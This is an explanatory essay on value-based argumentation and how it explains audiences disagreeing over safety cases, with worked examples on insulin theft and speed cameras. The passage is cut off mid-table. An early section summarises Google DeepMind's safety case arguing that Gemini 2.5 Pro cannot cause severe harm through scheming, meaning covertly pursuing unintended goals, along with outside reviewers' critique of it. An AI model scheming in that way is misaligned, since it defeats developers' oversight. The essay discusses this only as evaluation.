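# Value-based argumentation and why audiences reach different verdicts on the same safety case

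## Safety cases, arguments and audiences

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, other dangerous industries followed, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have recently begun to write safety cases too. Value-based argumentation, a method from the overlap of computer science and philosophy, models a debate so that whether an objection succeeds can depend on what the listener cares about most.

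Readers often disagree about a safety case because someone has misread the evidence. But a developer, a regulator and a member of the public may all follow every step correctly and still disagree about whether the system should go ahead. Whether it is "safe enough" also depends on how much each reader minds certain harms and wants certain benefits, which test results can't determine.

### What a safety case contains

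Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, as "clear, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context". The usual structure of a safety case predates its use for AI. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that link them, a scheme they adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. For example, a claim might be that a protection system shuts a plant down whenever the temperature passes 500 degrees. The evidence would be test results, and the argument would explain why those tests are a good guide to what will happen in the working plant.

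*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two parts to a safety case, the scope and the objectives. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who may use the system and with what safeguards. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until an argument convinces them otherwise.

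Google DeepMind published a real safety case in 2025 for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The top claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The company argues that a model would need both the stealth of a top human operator and a working awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. It supports the first premise with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with the model's results on test tasks.

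### Who writes it and who judges it

The developer normally writes the safety case, since it knows the system best. Someone else, inside or outside the company, reviews it and passes it to whoever makes the decision, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power, the regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses anyone to build or run a plant.

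Frontier AI has no such settled arrangement. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what the companies say. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach. Britain has no statute on frontier AI safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) assigns decisions about which risks society should accept to the Government, which is accountable to Parliament. It lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm.

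In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines and described safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power as still an aspiration. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, but the vetoes belong to OpenAI's own executives.

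*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as reasons why a developer's own safety case needs outside readers. Its six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on the Gemini argument. Any account of rational disagreement has to allow that a developer may find its own product safe because of self-interest rather than a difference in values.

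### Why "safe enough" is partly about what to do

Risk managers estimate a risk and decide whether to accept it in separate stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms for these stages. Risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be, and risk evaluation compares the result with criteria chosen beforehand. Some risk remains whatever the precautions, and Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much of it they are willing to tolerate.

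Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective that a system must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance for some new system is one in five million. The system fails that objective, but with the same test results it would pass if the limit were one in a million. Readers who accept all the evidence might still disagree about which limit to use, with those who expect larger medical benefits from the system more willing to accept the looser one.

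The choice of which harms to count works the same way. The reviewers of the Gemini safety case found no definition of "severe harm" in it. Google DeepMind had said elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide how severe a harm is. The reviewers replied that, without a consensus in society, the company still had to state the scale of harm it was covering. They then supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

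The reviewers countered the claim that severe harm takes great stealth with two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike crash easily passes the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's dollar loss falls well short of it, so whether that accident counts against the safety case depends on where the threshold is set.

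Public argument about AI divides in the same way, though usually less neatly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said in October 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and the freedom it gives people. Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, reports that Altman also rejected catastrophic risks and loss of control. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, answers that the vast majority of people would refuse the trade, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. The poll is consistent with that reading but does not prove it, because some of those people may simply think the dangers are more likely than Altman does, which would be a disagreement about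 facts.

### Arguments as points and arrows

A model of argument that leaves out values shows how much of such a dispute logic alone can settle. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard one in 1995. It omits the content of arguments and represents only the conflicts between them. Each argument is a point, and an arrow between two points is an attack, meaning that one argument is an objection to the other. A framework is a pair ⟨*Ar*, *att*⟩, where *Ar* is the set of arguments and *att* is the set of attacks among them. Every attack succeeds unless another argument counters it.

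An argument is accepted if it survives all the attacks on it, which Dung defines precisely using sets of arguments. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A set defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by a member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any bigger admissible set. Its arguments fit together and answer every successful attack on them. One framework may have several preferred extensions.

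The Gemini dispute is a small example. Let A be the argument that the model cannot do severe harm because it lacks the necessary stealth. Let B be the objection that severe harm needs no stealth, as the CrowdStrike accident showed. B attacks A and nothing attacks B, so the only preferred extension is {B}, and A is rejected. Now add an invented reply, C, that every change the model proposes goes through a gradual rollout that would have stopped the CrowdStrike update early. C attacks B and nothing attacks C, so B is rejected and A is acceptable again because C defends it. The preferred extension is now {A, C}. This result depends on whether the rollout really works that way, which an inspector could check.

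The result is different when two arguments attack each other. In *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) imagine themselves planning a trip to a conference in Paris. Trevor argues for the plane because it is quickest, and Katie argues for the train because it is much pleasanter. They cannot do both if they travel together, so each argument attacks the other, and the set containing both is not conflict-free. The set containing only the plane argument is admissible because that argument attacks its one attacker, and the same is true of the train argument. There are therefore two preferred extensions, {plane} and {train}, and the diagram is symmetrical between them.

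A more cautious rule, the grounded semantics, starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds only those they defend. Here both arguments are attacked, so it accepts neither. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in *Value-based Argumentation* that the cautious rule therefore rules out both sides of a dilemma, while the permissive rule allows either side but gives no reason to choose one over the other.

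Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe a proposal in which a factual argument must belong to every preferred extension, but an argument about what to do needs to belong to only one. This captures that Trevor and Katie have a choice, but it does not explain why Katie takes the train or help anyone predict from this trip what she will choose on the next. The gap is more serious for a regulator who has to publish reasons for a decision. If the plane became "release the system this month, because people will benefit from it" and the train became "test it until spring, because that lowers the chance of serious harm", the diagram would stay the same, and it would not give the regulator a reason to choose one option over the other.

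### Audiences, and the direction of fit

*The New Rhetoric*, a study of persuasion by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca that appeared in English in 1969, says that an argument is always addressed to an audience. Whether the argument is acceptable depends on that audience as well as on the argument itself and the objections to it. Perelman's academic background was in law, where opposing parties often appeal to different values and a judge must still decide. He later wrote that when people oppose each other over a decision, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation" but because they disagree about which rule applies, which ends to consider, what meaning to give to values and how to characterise the facts.

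Perelman's account is too generous as a description of all disagreement, since people do make errors of logic and calculation, and part of a safety engineer's job is to find them. But the last item on his list closely fits the dispute over "severe harm". Everyone in that dispute could agree on what happened at Knight Capital and still disagree about whether it counts as severe harm.

These audiences are mostly particular ones, meaning actual groups with their own commitments. Perelman also wrote of a universal audience, which bears on whose ranking should count. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give an example from British politics in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to justify deep cuts in income tax for the highly paid. At Conservative Party conferences, which were full of high earners, the party could simply say that people deserved to keep more of what they earned. That argument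 did not persuade most of the country, who did not pay the higher rates. For the wider public, the party defended the same policy by appealing to a different value, arguing that the benefits would trickle down to everyone.

Perelman observes that audiences differ. The philosopher John Searle offered a reason why they may differ without anyone being irrational, based on what he calls direction of fit. A belief should match the world. There is only one actual world, with one history, so a question about the present or the past has a right answer, and believing something because one would like it to be true is wishful thinking. A plan, however, is an attempt to make the world match what somebody wants. Many futures are possible, and people with different values can reasonably try for different ones. Searle wrote that even among perfectly rational agents with perfect information, "rational disagreement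 will still occur".

Facts still limit the choice. If the railway is on strike, Katie cannot take the train, however much Katie prizes comfort.

A safety case contains both directions of fit, often within a single sentence. "The chance of a fatal accident is below one in ten million a year" has to match the world, and if a developer and a regulator disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. "The system is safe enough to release" includes that claim and adds a proposal about what to do. A developer who understates the risk to ship the product is making a factual mistake, but one who accepts the regulator's estimate and still wants to ship for the sake of the benefits is not. Searle's distinction does not show that the second developer is right to ship, and a critic can still call the decision reckless, but the critic will have to argue about ends because better data will not settle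 the disagreement.

Value-based argumentation changes Dung's diagram by dropping the assumption that an unanswered attack always succeeds. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Sarah, who is planning a holiday and is told that she couldn't afford it if she bought a new car. The objection is true, but she would rather have the holiday, so she ignores it and makes do with her old car. Jeremy, who loves cars, hears the same objection and cancels the trip.

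## Hal and Carla's insulin: how a ranking of values decides a dispute

There was only one objection to Sarah's holiday, so anyone who knew that she preferred a holiday to a new car could predict her answer. When several arguments attack one another, the effects of preferring one value to another can be hard to see without working through them. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) showed this with a moral puzzle about insulin.

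Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident he did not cause. About to fall into a coma, he hurries to the home of Carla, another diabetic. She is not home, so he lets himself in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe Carla compensation?

The legal philosopher Jules Coleman thought Hal could take the insulin but had to compensate Carla. The legal scholar George Christie replied that Hal could take it even if he were too poor to pay, since nobody should die of poverty. Christie concluded that Hal has no duty to pay even when he can afford to. That step is doubtful, because a reason to excuse people who cannot pay does not obviously excuse those who can. Bench-Capon turned the disagreement into arguments A to D below, then added E to H to see what would change.

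| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Hal was justified, because people may use others' property to save their own lives | life | E |
| B: It is wrong to infringe someone's property rights | property | A |
| C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | property | B, F |
| D: Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty | life | C |
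| E: Poverty is no defence to theft, and the law prosecutes starving people who steal food | property | D |
| F: Hal is endangering Carla's life | life | A |
| G: Carla has plenty of insulin | fact | F, H |
| H: Carla does not have plenty of insulin | fact | G |

### The five parts of the framework

A value-based argumentation framework has five parts, ⟨*Ar*, *att*, *V*, *val*, *P*⟩. The arguments *Ar* and the attacks *att* come from Dung's model. *V* is a non-empty set of values, and *val* is a function assigning each argument one value from *V*. *P* is the set of possible audiences, each of which is an ordering of the values.

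For Coleman's version of the debate, *Ar* is {A, B, C} and *att* contains two attacks, B on A and C on B. *V* is {life, property}, with *val*(A) = life and *val*(B) = *val*(C) = property. *P* contains two audiences, one that ranks life above property and one that ranks property above life. Whoever builds the framework has to supply the value labels as input.

We can find out what one audience should accept by replacing *P* with that audience's preferences. This gives an audience-specific framework, ⟨*Ar*, *att*, *V*, *val*, *Valpref*ₐ⟩, where *Valpref*ₐ lists the pairs of values in which audience *a* prefers one to the other. The preferences must be consistent, so an audience that prefers life to property and property to privacy must also prefer life to privacy, and it cannot prefer both life to property and property to life.

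An argument *x* defeats an argument *y* for audience *a* if *x* attacks *y* and *a* does not prefer *val*(*y*) to *val*(*x*). An attack therefore succeeds when the two arguments have the same value or when the audience has no preference between their values. It fails only when the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack.

Dung's definitions of conflict-free sets, admissible sets and preferred extensions still apply, with defeat in place of attack. An audience can therefore accept an argument together with an objection to it. Someone who puts life first can accept both A and B, holding that Hal infringed Carla's rights but was justified.

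Leila Amgoud and Srdjan Vesic proposed a different rule, under which an argument that resists an attack also defeats its attacker. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that this erases the difference between a refuted objection and one that a decision-maker must acknowledge without acting on it. That difference is worth keeping in a safety case, because a regulator who approves a system despite a sound privacy objection should be able to leave the objection on the record.

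### What each audience accepts

Bench-Capon's procedure for finding an audience's preferred extension is short enough to do by hand:

1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience.
2. Accept every argument that nothing now attacks.
3. Remove every argument that an accepted argument defeats, together with the removed argument's own attacks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to accept or remove.

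The debate with arguments A to F contains seven attacks. For an audience that puts life first, three of them fail because a property argument cannot defeat a life argument: B on A, E on D, and C on F. This leaves D and F unattacked, so the audience accepts both. D defeats C, and F defeats A. No remaining argument attacks B or E, so the audience accepts B, D, E and F.

An audience that puts property first deletes D's attack on C and A's attack on E, so it accepts C and E immediately. C defeats B and F, and E defeats D. That leaves A with no attackers, so this audience accepts A, C and E. The table lists the results for each stage of the debate. Once factual arguments enter, both audiences rank fact above their other values.

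| Debate | Life before property | Property before life |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A, C | A, C |
| With D | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| With E | A, B, D | A, C, E |
| With F | B, D, E, F | A, C, E |
| With G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |
| With H | A, B, D, G *or* B, D, E, F, H | A, C, E, G *or* A, C, E, H |

Bench-Capon lists the set B, D, F, H for the last case under the life-first ranking. E also belongs in the set by the paper's definitions, because only A attacks it and F defeats A.

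### Objective and subjective acceptance

An argument is objectively acceptable if every ranking the framework allows leads to its acceptance. It is subjectively acceptable if some rankings do and others do not, and indefensible if none does. (Bench-Capon's 2003 definition of subjective acceptance also covers arguments that every audience accepts, but later papers keep the categories separate.)

In Coleman's debate, A is objectively acceptable, though the two audiences accept it for different reasons. For the life-first audience, B's attack on A fails because A has the more important value. For the property-first audience, that attack would succeed, but C defeats B. Both audiences agree that Hal may take the insulin and must compensate Carla, so they would not need to discuss their values.

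Christie's argument D divides the two audiences over compensation. Only the property-first audience still accepts C, but both still accept A. In Dung's model, which does not include values, D defeats C, and this leaves B free to defeat A. Adding D therefore has the perverse effect of defeating Hal's justification, even though Christie put D forward on Hal's side.

The same thing happens to an audience that has not decided between life and property, because all the attacks succeed for it. It rejects A even though it would accept A whichever value it ranked higher. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2005), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, avoid this by considering every complete ranking compatible with the audience's existing preferences and asking which arguments are accepted under all of them. The undecided audience can accept A by that test.

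Someone who wants Hal to pay might reply to Christie with E, that poverty is no defence to theft, but E changes neither audience's verdict. E cannot defeat D for an audience that ranks life first. An audience that ranks property first doesn't need E, because D already fails to defeat C. Persuading the life-first audience would take an argument based on life.

F is such an argument, and adding it makes A only subjectively acceptable. Although A appeals to life, only the audience that puts property first still lets Hal take the insulin. People who put life first excuse Hal from paying, because of D, so nothing guarantees that Carla will get her insulin back, and she remains in danger. People who put property first make him pay, which also removes the danger. The value an argument appeals to therefore does not reliably show which audiences will accept it.

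Adding values can also leave an argument with no supporters. Bench-Capon and colleagues give an example in which an argument faces two objections, each with a single reply. Suppose that one objection rests on life and its reply on property, while the other rests on property and its reply on life. Dung's model accepts the argument because both objections have replies. But if life comes first, the reply to the life objection fails, and if property comes first, the reply to the property objection fails. A safety case could therefore fail to convince any audience even if the developer has answered every objection.

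Even an "objective" result depends on which arguments and attacks the framework contains. Bench-Capon's earlier *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) models the same puzzle differently. It includes the argument that nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's. It also uses the duty to compensate in two ways, as an objection to Hal's unconditional right to the insulin and as an answer to the danger he creates for Carla. In this version, Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it, under both rankings, and the claim that he was justified regardless is indefensible.

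If Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself, the argument about the danger to her no longer applies. The duty to compensate then holds only for those who put property first. An objectively acceptable conclusion holds under every ranking of values, so a critic who dislikes it gains nothing by disputing the ranking and should look for a missing argument or a mistaken attack.

### Why one ranking gives one answer

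Until G and H attack each other, each ranking in the table produces exactly one set of arguments. Bench-Capon proved that this always holds when no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. A cycle is a path of attacks that leads back to its starting point, as with the plane and train arguments.

In a framework with no cycles, a path from any argument to one of its attackers, then to one of that attacker's attackers, and so on, can never return to an argument it has already visited. There are finitely many arguments, so the path must end at one that nothing attacks. The procedure therefore always has an argument to accept. It never involves a choice, because it must accept every unattacked argument and reject whatever an accepted argument defeats. The remaining arguments still have no cycles, so the same reasoning applies until every argument has a verdict.

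An audience still reaches only one answer when attacks form cycles, provided that each cycle contains at least two values. Somewhere in each cycle, an argument with the value that the audience ranks lowest of those in the cycle attacks an argument with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, and deleting it breaks the cycle. Breaking every cycle this way leaves a framework without cycles, which has only one answer.

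The proof holds only if the audience has ranked all the values. If the plane argument is labelled "speed" and the train argument "comfort", an audience that prefers speed has one answer, the plane. An audience with no preference between the two values still has both answers, as in Dung's model.

Bench-Capon sees a cycle of arguments that share a single value as a sure sign of faulty reasoning. A cycle with an odd number of arguments is a paradox, and one with an even number is a dilemma that people should resolve before they argue about values. This seems too strict. When two patients need the only available ventilator, the argument for each appeals to the value of life, and nobody has reasoned badly. The theorem doesn't cover that choice unless the modeller treats the two patients' lives as different values, which would force the audience to rank one patient above the other.

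### Rings with an odd number of arguments

Dung's model has particular trouble with odd cycles. Suppose three arguments attack one another in a ring. Accepting one means rejecting the argument it attacks, which frees the third to defeat the first, so the only preferred extension is the empty set. But if the ring contains exactly two values, at least one of its arguments is objectively acceptable.

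Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (2004), retell the insulin case as three arguments that attack one another in a cycle. The first, "Hal may take the insulin, or he will die", rests on life. The second, "Hal must replace the insulin", and the third, "Hal must not take the insulin, because it is Carla's", both rest on property. The first attacks the second because Hal could take the insulin even if he were unable to replace it. The second attacks the third because replacing the insulin respects Carla's ownership. The third attacks the first.

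If an audience ranks life above property, the appeal to Carla's ownership cannot defeat Hal's claim. If it ranks property above life, Hal's claim cannot defeat the duty to replace the insulin. That duty then defeats the appeal to ownership, which was the only argument against Hal's claim. Both audiences therefore accept that Hal may take the insulin, and they differ only over whether he has to replace it.

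The proof for longer rings divides the ring into chains, or runs of neighbouring arguments with the same value. With two values, the chains alternate between them, so the number of chains is even. If every chain had an odd length, the total number of arguments would be even, so a ring with an odd number of arguments must contain a chain of even length.

The audience accepts the argument just after this even chain under both rankings. If the audience prefers that argument's value, the chain's attack on it fails. If the audience prefers the chain's value, nothing can defeat the first argument in the chain. The first argument then defeats the second, the third stands and defeats the fourth, and so on. The last argument in the chain has an even position, so it is defeated, and the argument after it has no attacker left.

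An attack from outside the ring or a third value can change the result. If the three arguments in a ring all have different values, an audience can reject any one of them by ranking its attacker's value first. More generally, an argument under attack can be objectively acceptable only if the framework has fewer values than arguments, because otherwise some audience will rank the attacker's value first.

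### Facts come first

Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank above all others. Suppose someone rejects A because of F, the danger to Carla, and then learns G, that she has plenty of insulin. Bench-Capon says they can't hold on to F by saying they care more about life than about facts. If Carla has plenty, leaving her insulin alone does nothing to protect her life, and insisting otherwise is wishful thinking. With fact ranked first, G defeats F for every audience, and A becomes objectively acceptable again. The rule assumes that people can agree on what counts as a fact, although deciding how much evidence is enough may already involve values.

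H disputes G, and since both are factual arguments, ranking the values can't settle which to accept. Each audience therefore has two preferred extensions, one for each version of the facts. People who put property first accept A in both, while those who put life first accept it only if Carla has plenty of insulin. No argument in this final version of the debate is accepted under both rankings and both versions of the facts.

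When the aim is to persuade, Bench-Capon gives the benefit of the doubt to the person being persuaded. A challenger may choose to believe H, but a defender of Hal cannot expect to convince anyone by simply choosing G, and has to settle the factual question first. People who tell the story usually do this by stipulating that Hal checked Carla's supply before he used any. In a safety case, the developer likewise cannot count on reviewers to read an ambiguous test result in its favour.

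Hal may have to act before anyone can settle the facts. Atkinson and Bench-Capon rebuilt the case around this difficulty in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (2008). In their version, Hal and Carla each know only whether they have money of their own. They treated Hal's life and Carla's as separate values and replaced property with freedom, which Hal or Carla loses by running out of money. They also allowed an argument to promote more than one value, so compensating Carla protects both her life and her freedom.

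If neither Hal nor Carla has money, Carla cannot replace the insulin, and only an audience that ranks Hal's life above hers lets him take it. If at least one of them has money, an audience need only rank Hal's life above Carla's freedom to let him take it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon take the moral point of view to be one that treats the two people as equals and ranks life above freedom. On that view, Hal may take the insulin if at least one of them has money, and he clearly has to compensate Carla only when he has money and she does not.

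Hal has no money and cannot tell whether Carla could afford more insulin. If he never took hers, he would sometimes die to save her an expense she could afford. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore call taking the insulin excusable, even though it is the wrong choice if she turns out to have no money. Hal can use a value-based framework to work out what to accept in each situation, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon had to add a further principle for how he should act when he doesn't know which situation he is in.

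### How hard the calculation is

For a single complete ranking, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks, provided that no cycle lies within one value. Questions about all possible rankings are harder, because *k* values have *k*! rankings (*k* factorial, or *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1). Two values have two rankings, three have six, and five have 120. Putting fact first helps a little, since it fixes one value's place.

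Three values can be ranked in six ways, but different rankings can give the same verdict. In *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) use the example of a dispute over a city development, with two arguments each about sustainability, economics and traffic. The six rankings produce only three different sets of accepted arguments. Both traffic arguments are objectively acceptable, meaning that they are accepted under every ranking.

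One of the two sustainability arguments survives only when traffic is ranked first, economics second and sustainability last. It conflicts with the other sustainability argument, which only an economic argument can defeat, and that economic argument needs a traffic argument to defend it. Like Hal's justification, the surviving argument does best when its own value is ranked last.

Ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and Kim and colleagues consider checking them all impractical. That may be too pessimistic for a small debate, since each check is quick, but 20 values have more than two quintillion rankings. A cleverer method might avoid checking every ranking, but Dunne and Bench-Capon showed why nobody should expect a method that is fast in every case.

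They proved that deciding whether an argument is accepted under at least one ranking is NP-complete. NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" is quick to verify given the right evidence. Here the evidence is a ranking, and anyone can run the procedure on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves all cases of them quickly. Deciding whether an argument is accepted under every ranking is coNP-complete. coNP is the corresponding class for which a "no" is quick to verify, and here the evidence is a single ranking under which the argument is rejected.

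Their proof turns a famous hard problem into a question about audiences. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula satisfies all its clauses, such as "*x* or not *y* or *z*". For each variable they build a ring of four arguments that alternates between two values used only for that variable. Ranking one value higher saves one pair of arguments in the ring and stands for "true", while the reverse ranking saves the other pair and stands for "false".

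Each clause becomes an argument that attacks a final argument. A variable's surviving arguments can defeat the clauses that its truth value satisfies. Some audience accepts the final argument exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for finding such an audience would also solve the formula quickly. To cover the question of whether every audience accepts an argument, Dunne and Bench-Capon add one more argument, which only the final argument attacks. All audiences accept this added argument exactly when the formula has no solution.

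The problem can stay hard even when the diagram of attacks is simple. Dunne notes in *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions* that it is hard even when the attacks form a binary tree and no more than three arguments share a value, although trees are easy in Dung's model. Kim and colleagues found that it can stay hard when at most two arguments share a value. It becomes easy if, in addition, the arguments divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group. For other cases, Dunne translates the question into a logical formula and runs a satisfiability solver on it, because engineers have spent years making these programs fast. Bench-Capon's own answer to the difficulty is that most disputes involve few values, often only two.

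Working backwards from everything a person accepts, Bench-Capon and colleagues can quickly find value preferences that would produce exactly that position, or show that none exist. If the person accepts both an argument and its attacker, they must prefer the value of the argument under attack to the attacker's value. The method collects these required preferences, checks that they are consistent, and then checks that the accepted arguments defeat every argument the person left out.

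Suppose someone in the debate over Hal believes that he was justified (A), that nobody should die of poverty (D), and that poverty is no defence to theft (E). Each belief may sound reasonable alone, but no ranking of life and property allows all three. A attacks E, so accepting both requires ranking property above life. E also attacks D, so accepting D and E together requires ranking life above property.

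## Speed cameras: building the arguments from a model of the choice

Bench-Capon wrote the arguments about Hal and Carla by hand and chose a value label for each one, so readers have to trust that he left out nothing important. That trust is harder to justify when the person writing the arguments also wants a particular verdict, as the developer of a safety case usually does. Another way to build a framework is to start with a model of the choice, which lists the available actions, the possible outcomes of each, and the values each outcome would help or harm. Anyone can then derive the arguments from the model and check whether one is missing.

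*Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2011) applies this method to a British debate about reducing road deaths. The government can install speed cameras, educate drivers or do nothing. The paper builds its model from imagined replies to a Green Paper, a document in which the British government asks for views before it settles on a policy. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reworked the example in their 2021 survey. Neither version uses real data on cameras, so the example illustrates the method but is not a guide to road policy.

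### A template for arguments about what to do

The method needs a template for practical arguments, which Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, set out along with the ways to attack it. An argument that fits the template has five parts:

- the current circumstances
- an action to take in them
- the new circumstances that the action would bring about
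- the goal, meaning the feature of the new circumstances that people want
- the value, meaning the reason they want it

The template extends an earlier one by the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which an action achieves a goal. Walton's term "goal" covered three different things, which an example from the 2006 paper separates. Someone in Liverpool wants to catch a train to London because a friend there is about to leave for Australia. If the aim is to be in London by half past four, the only alternatives are other ways of getting there, such as driving. If the aim is to see the friend, they could meet at Heathrow Airport instead. If the friendship is what matters, a phone call and an apology might be enough.

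The argument for speed cameras starts with the current circumstances, in which many drivers speed and too many people die on the roads. Its conclusion is that the government should install cameras, because drivers would then obey the limits and fewer people would die, which would promote the value of life. The template also has a negative version, for arguing against an action because it would harm a value.

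An argument like this creates a presumption in favour of the action, which lasts until someone raises a critical question that its supporters can't answer. The 2006 paper lists sixteen critical questions, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon later added one about how other people will act.

| Subject | What a critic can ask |
|---|---|
| Facts (nine questions) | Are the circumstances as described? Would the action have these effects, would they include the goal, and would the goal promote the value? Are the circumstances, the action, its effects and the goal possible at all? Might other people act differently? |
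| Alternatives and side effects (seven questions) | Could something else produce the same effects, the same goal or the same value? Would a side effect harm this value, or another one? Would the action promote another value too, or rule out an action that would? |
| Legitimacy (one question) | Is the value worth promoting? |

Atkinson and colleagues recommend settling the facts before arguing about what is best. They point out that governments often divide the work this way: advisers establish the facts, and ministers choose between actions according to their own values. They group the question of legitimacy with disputes about language, which they expect people to settle easily before the debate begins.

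That seems optimistic, because two people can agree on what "compliance with the law" means while one of them thinks it worthless unless it prevents harm. That person wants compliance taken off the list of values altogether. Ranking it last would not be enough, because an audience still accepts an argument based on its lowest value if nothing attacks it.

### States, joint actions and values

The model, an action-based alternating transition system with values, maps possible situations and the moves between them. It has a starting state *q*₀ and a set *Q* of states, each described by which of a few chosen statements are true in it. Each agent has a set of actions, and a joint action *j* combines one action from every agent. The function τ gives the state τ(*q*, *j*) that results when the agents perform *j* in state *q*. For each value, the function δ labels a move between two states as promoting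 that value (+), harming it (−) or leaving it unchanged (=). Another function does the same for actions that affect a value whatever state they lead to.

In this model, the template gives an argument for an action whenever some joint action *j* that includes it leads from *q*₀ to a state where the goal is newly true, and that move has a + for some value. The critical questions become checks on the model. Someone who disputes an action's effects is saying that τ(*q*₀, *j*) is a different state. Someone who asks how other people will act is pointing to another joint action in which the government makes the same choice but which leads to a different state.

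Atkinson and colleagues built the road-safety model in four steps. Road-safety campaigners want cameras in order to save lives. Their argument assumes that cameras make drivers slow down, that slower driving causes fewer accidents, and that fewer accidents mean fewer deaths. Writing out these assumptions made it easier to see where other respondents disagreed.

Some people denied that speeding causes the deaths, so the second version of the model added an agent called "nature", which may or may not reduce accidents when drivers slow down. Supporters of cameras could answer that obeying the law is worthwhile even if it saves no lives, so compliance became a value. The third version added the budget and the rival proposal to educate drivers. The fourth added privacy and the value of freedom, because civil liberties groups objected that cameras reveal where people go.

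Three yes-or-no statements describe each state: whether there are too many road deaths, whether many drivers speed, and whether the government respects privacy. This makes eight states possible, and the model uses seven of them. The government has three choices, and drivers and nature have two each. This makes twelve joint actions possible, and the model uses six of them.

| Government | Drivers | Deaths fall? | Values promoted | Values harmed |
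|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Keep speeding | No | none | none |
| Installs cameras | Keep speeding | No | budget | freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | Yes | life, compliance | freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | No | compliance | freedom |
| Educates drivers | Slow down | Yes | life, compliance | budget |
| Educates drivers | Keep speeding | Yes | life | budget |

Cameras help the budget only when they fail to slow anyone down, because the government then collects more in fines than it expected. Education always costs more than the budget allows, but it also always saves lives, on the assumption that educated drivers either slow down or handle their speed better. The model allows for cameras failing but not education, which gives education an advantage before anyone ranks the values. Someone who doubts that driver education works would need to add a row to the table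 in which it fails.

The people who build the model also decide which options to leave out. Atkinson and colleagues imagine a policy analyst rejecting a proposal for more traffic police, partly because police are needed more for counter-terrorism and street crime. They describe this as deciding that the action is not possible. But the analyst is ranking street crime above road deaths, and recording that ranking as an impossibility takes it out of the debate.

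They also consider a critic who argues that speed does not cause accidents and so wants to abolish speed limits. In the model, abolition would promote compliance, since nobody can break a limit that doesn't exist, and would harm nothing. The relevant critical question is whether the goal really promotes the value. Someone who cares about respect for the law might well answer that abolishing a law does not promote that respect.

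### The arguments for and against

Atkinson and colleagues derive seven arguments from the table by treating each promoted value as a reason to act and each harmed value as a reason not to.

| Argument | Factual objections | Other attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, for life | Drivers may not slow down; slowing down may not save lives | Freedom objection; both arguments for education |
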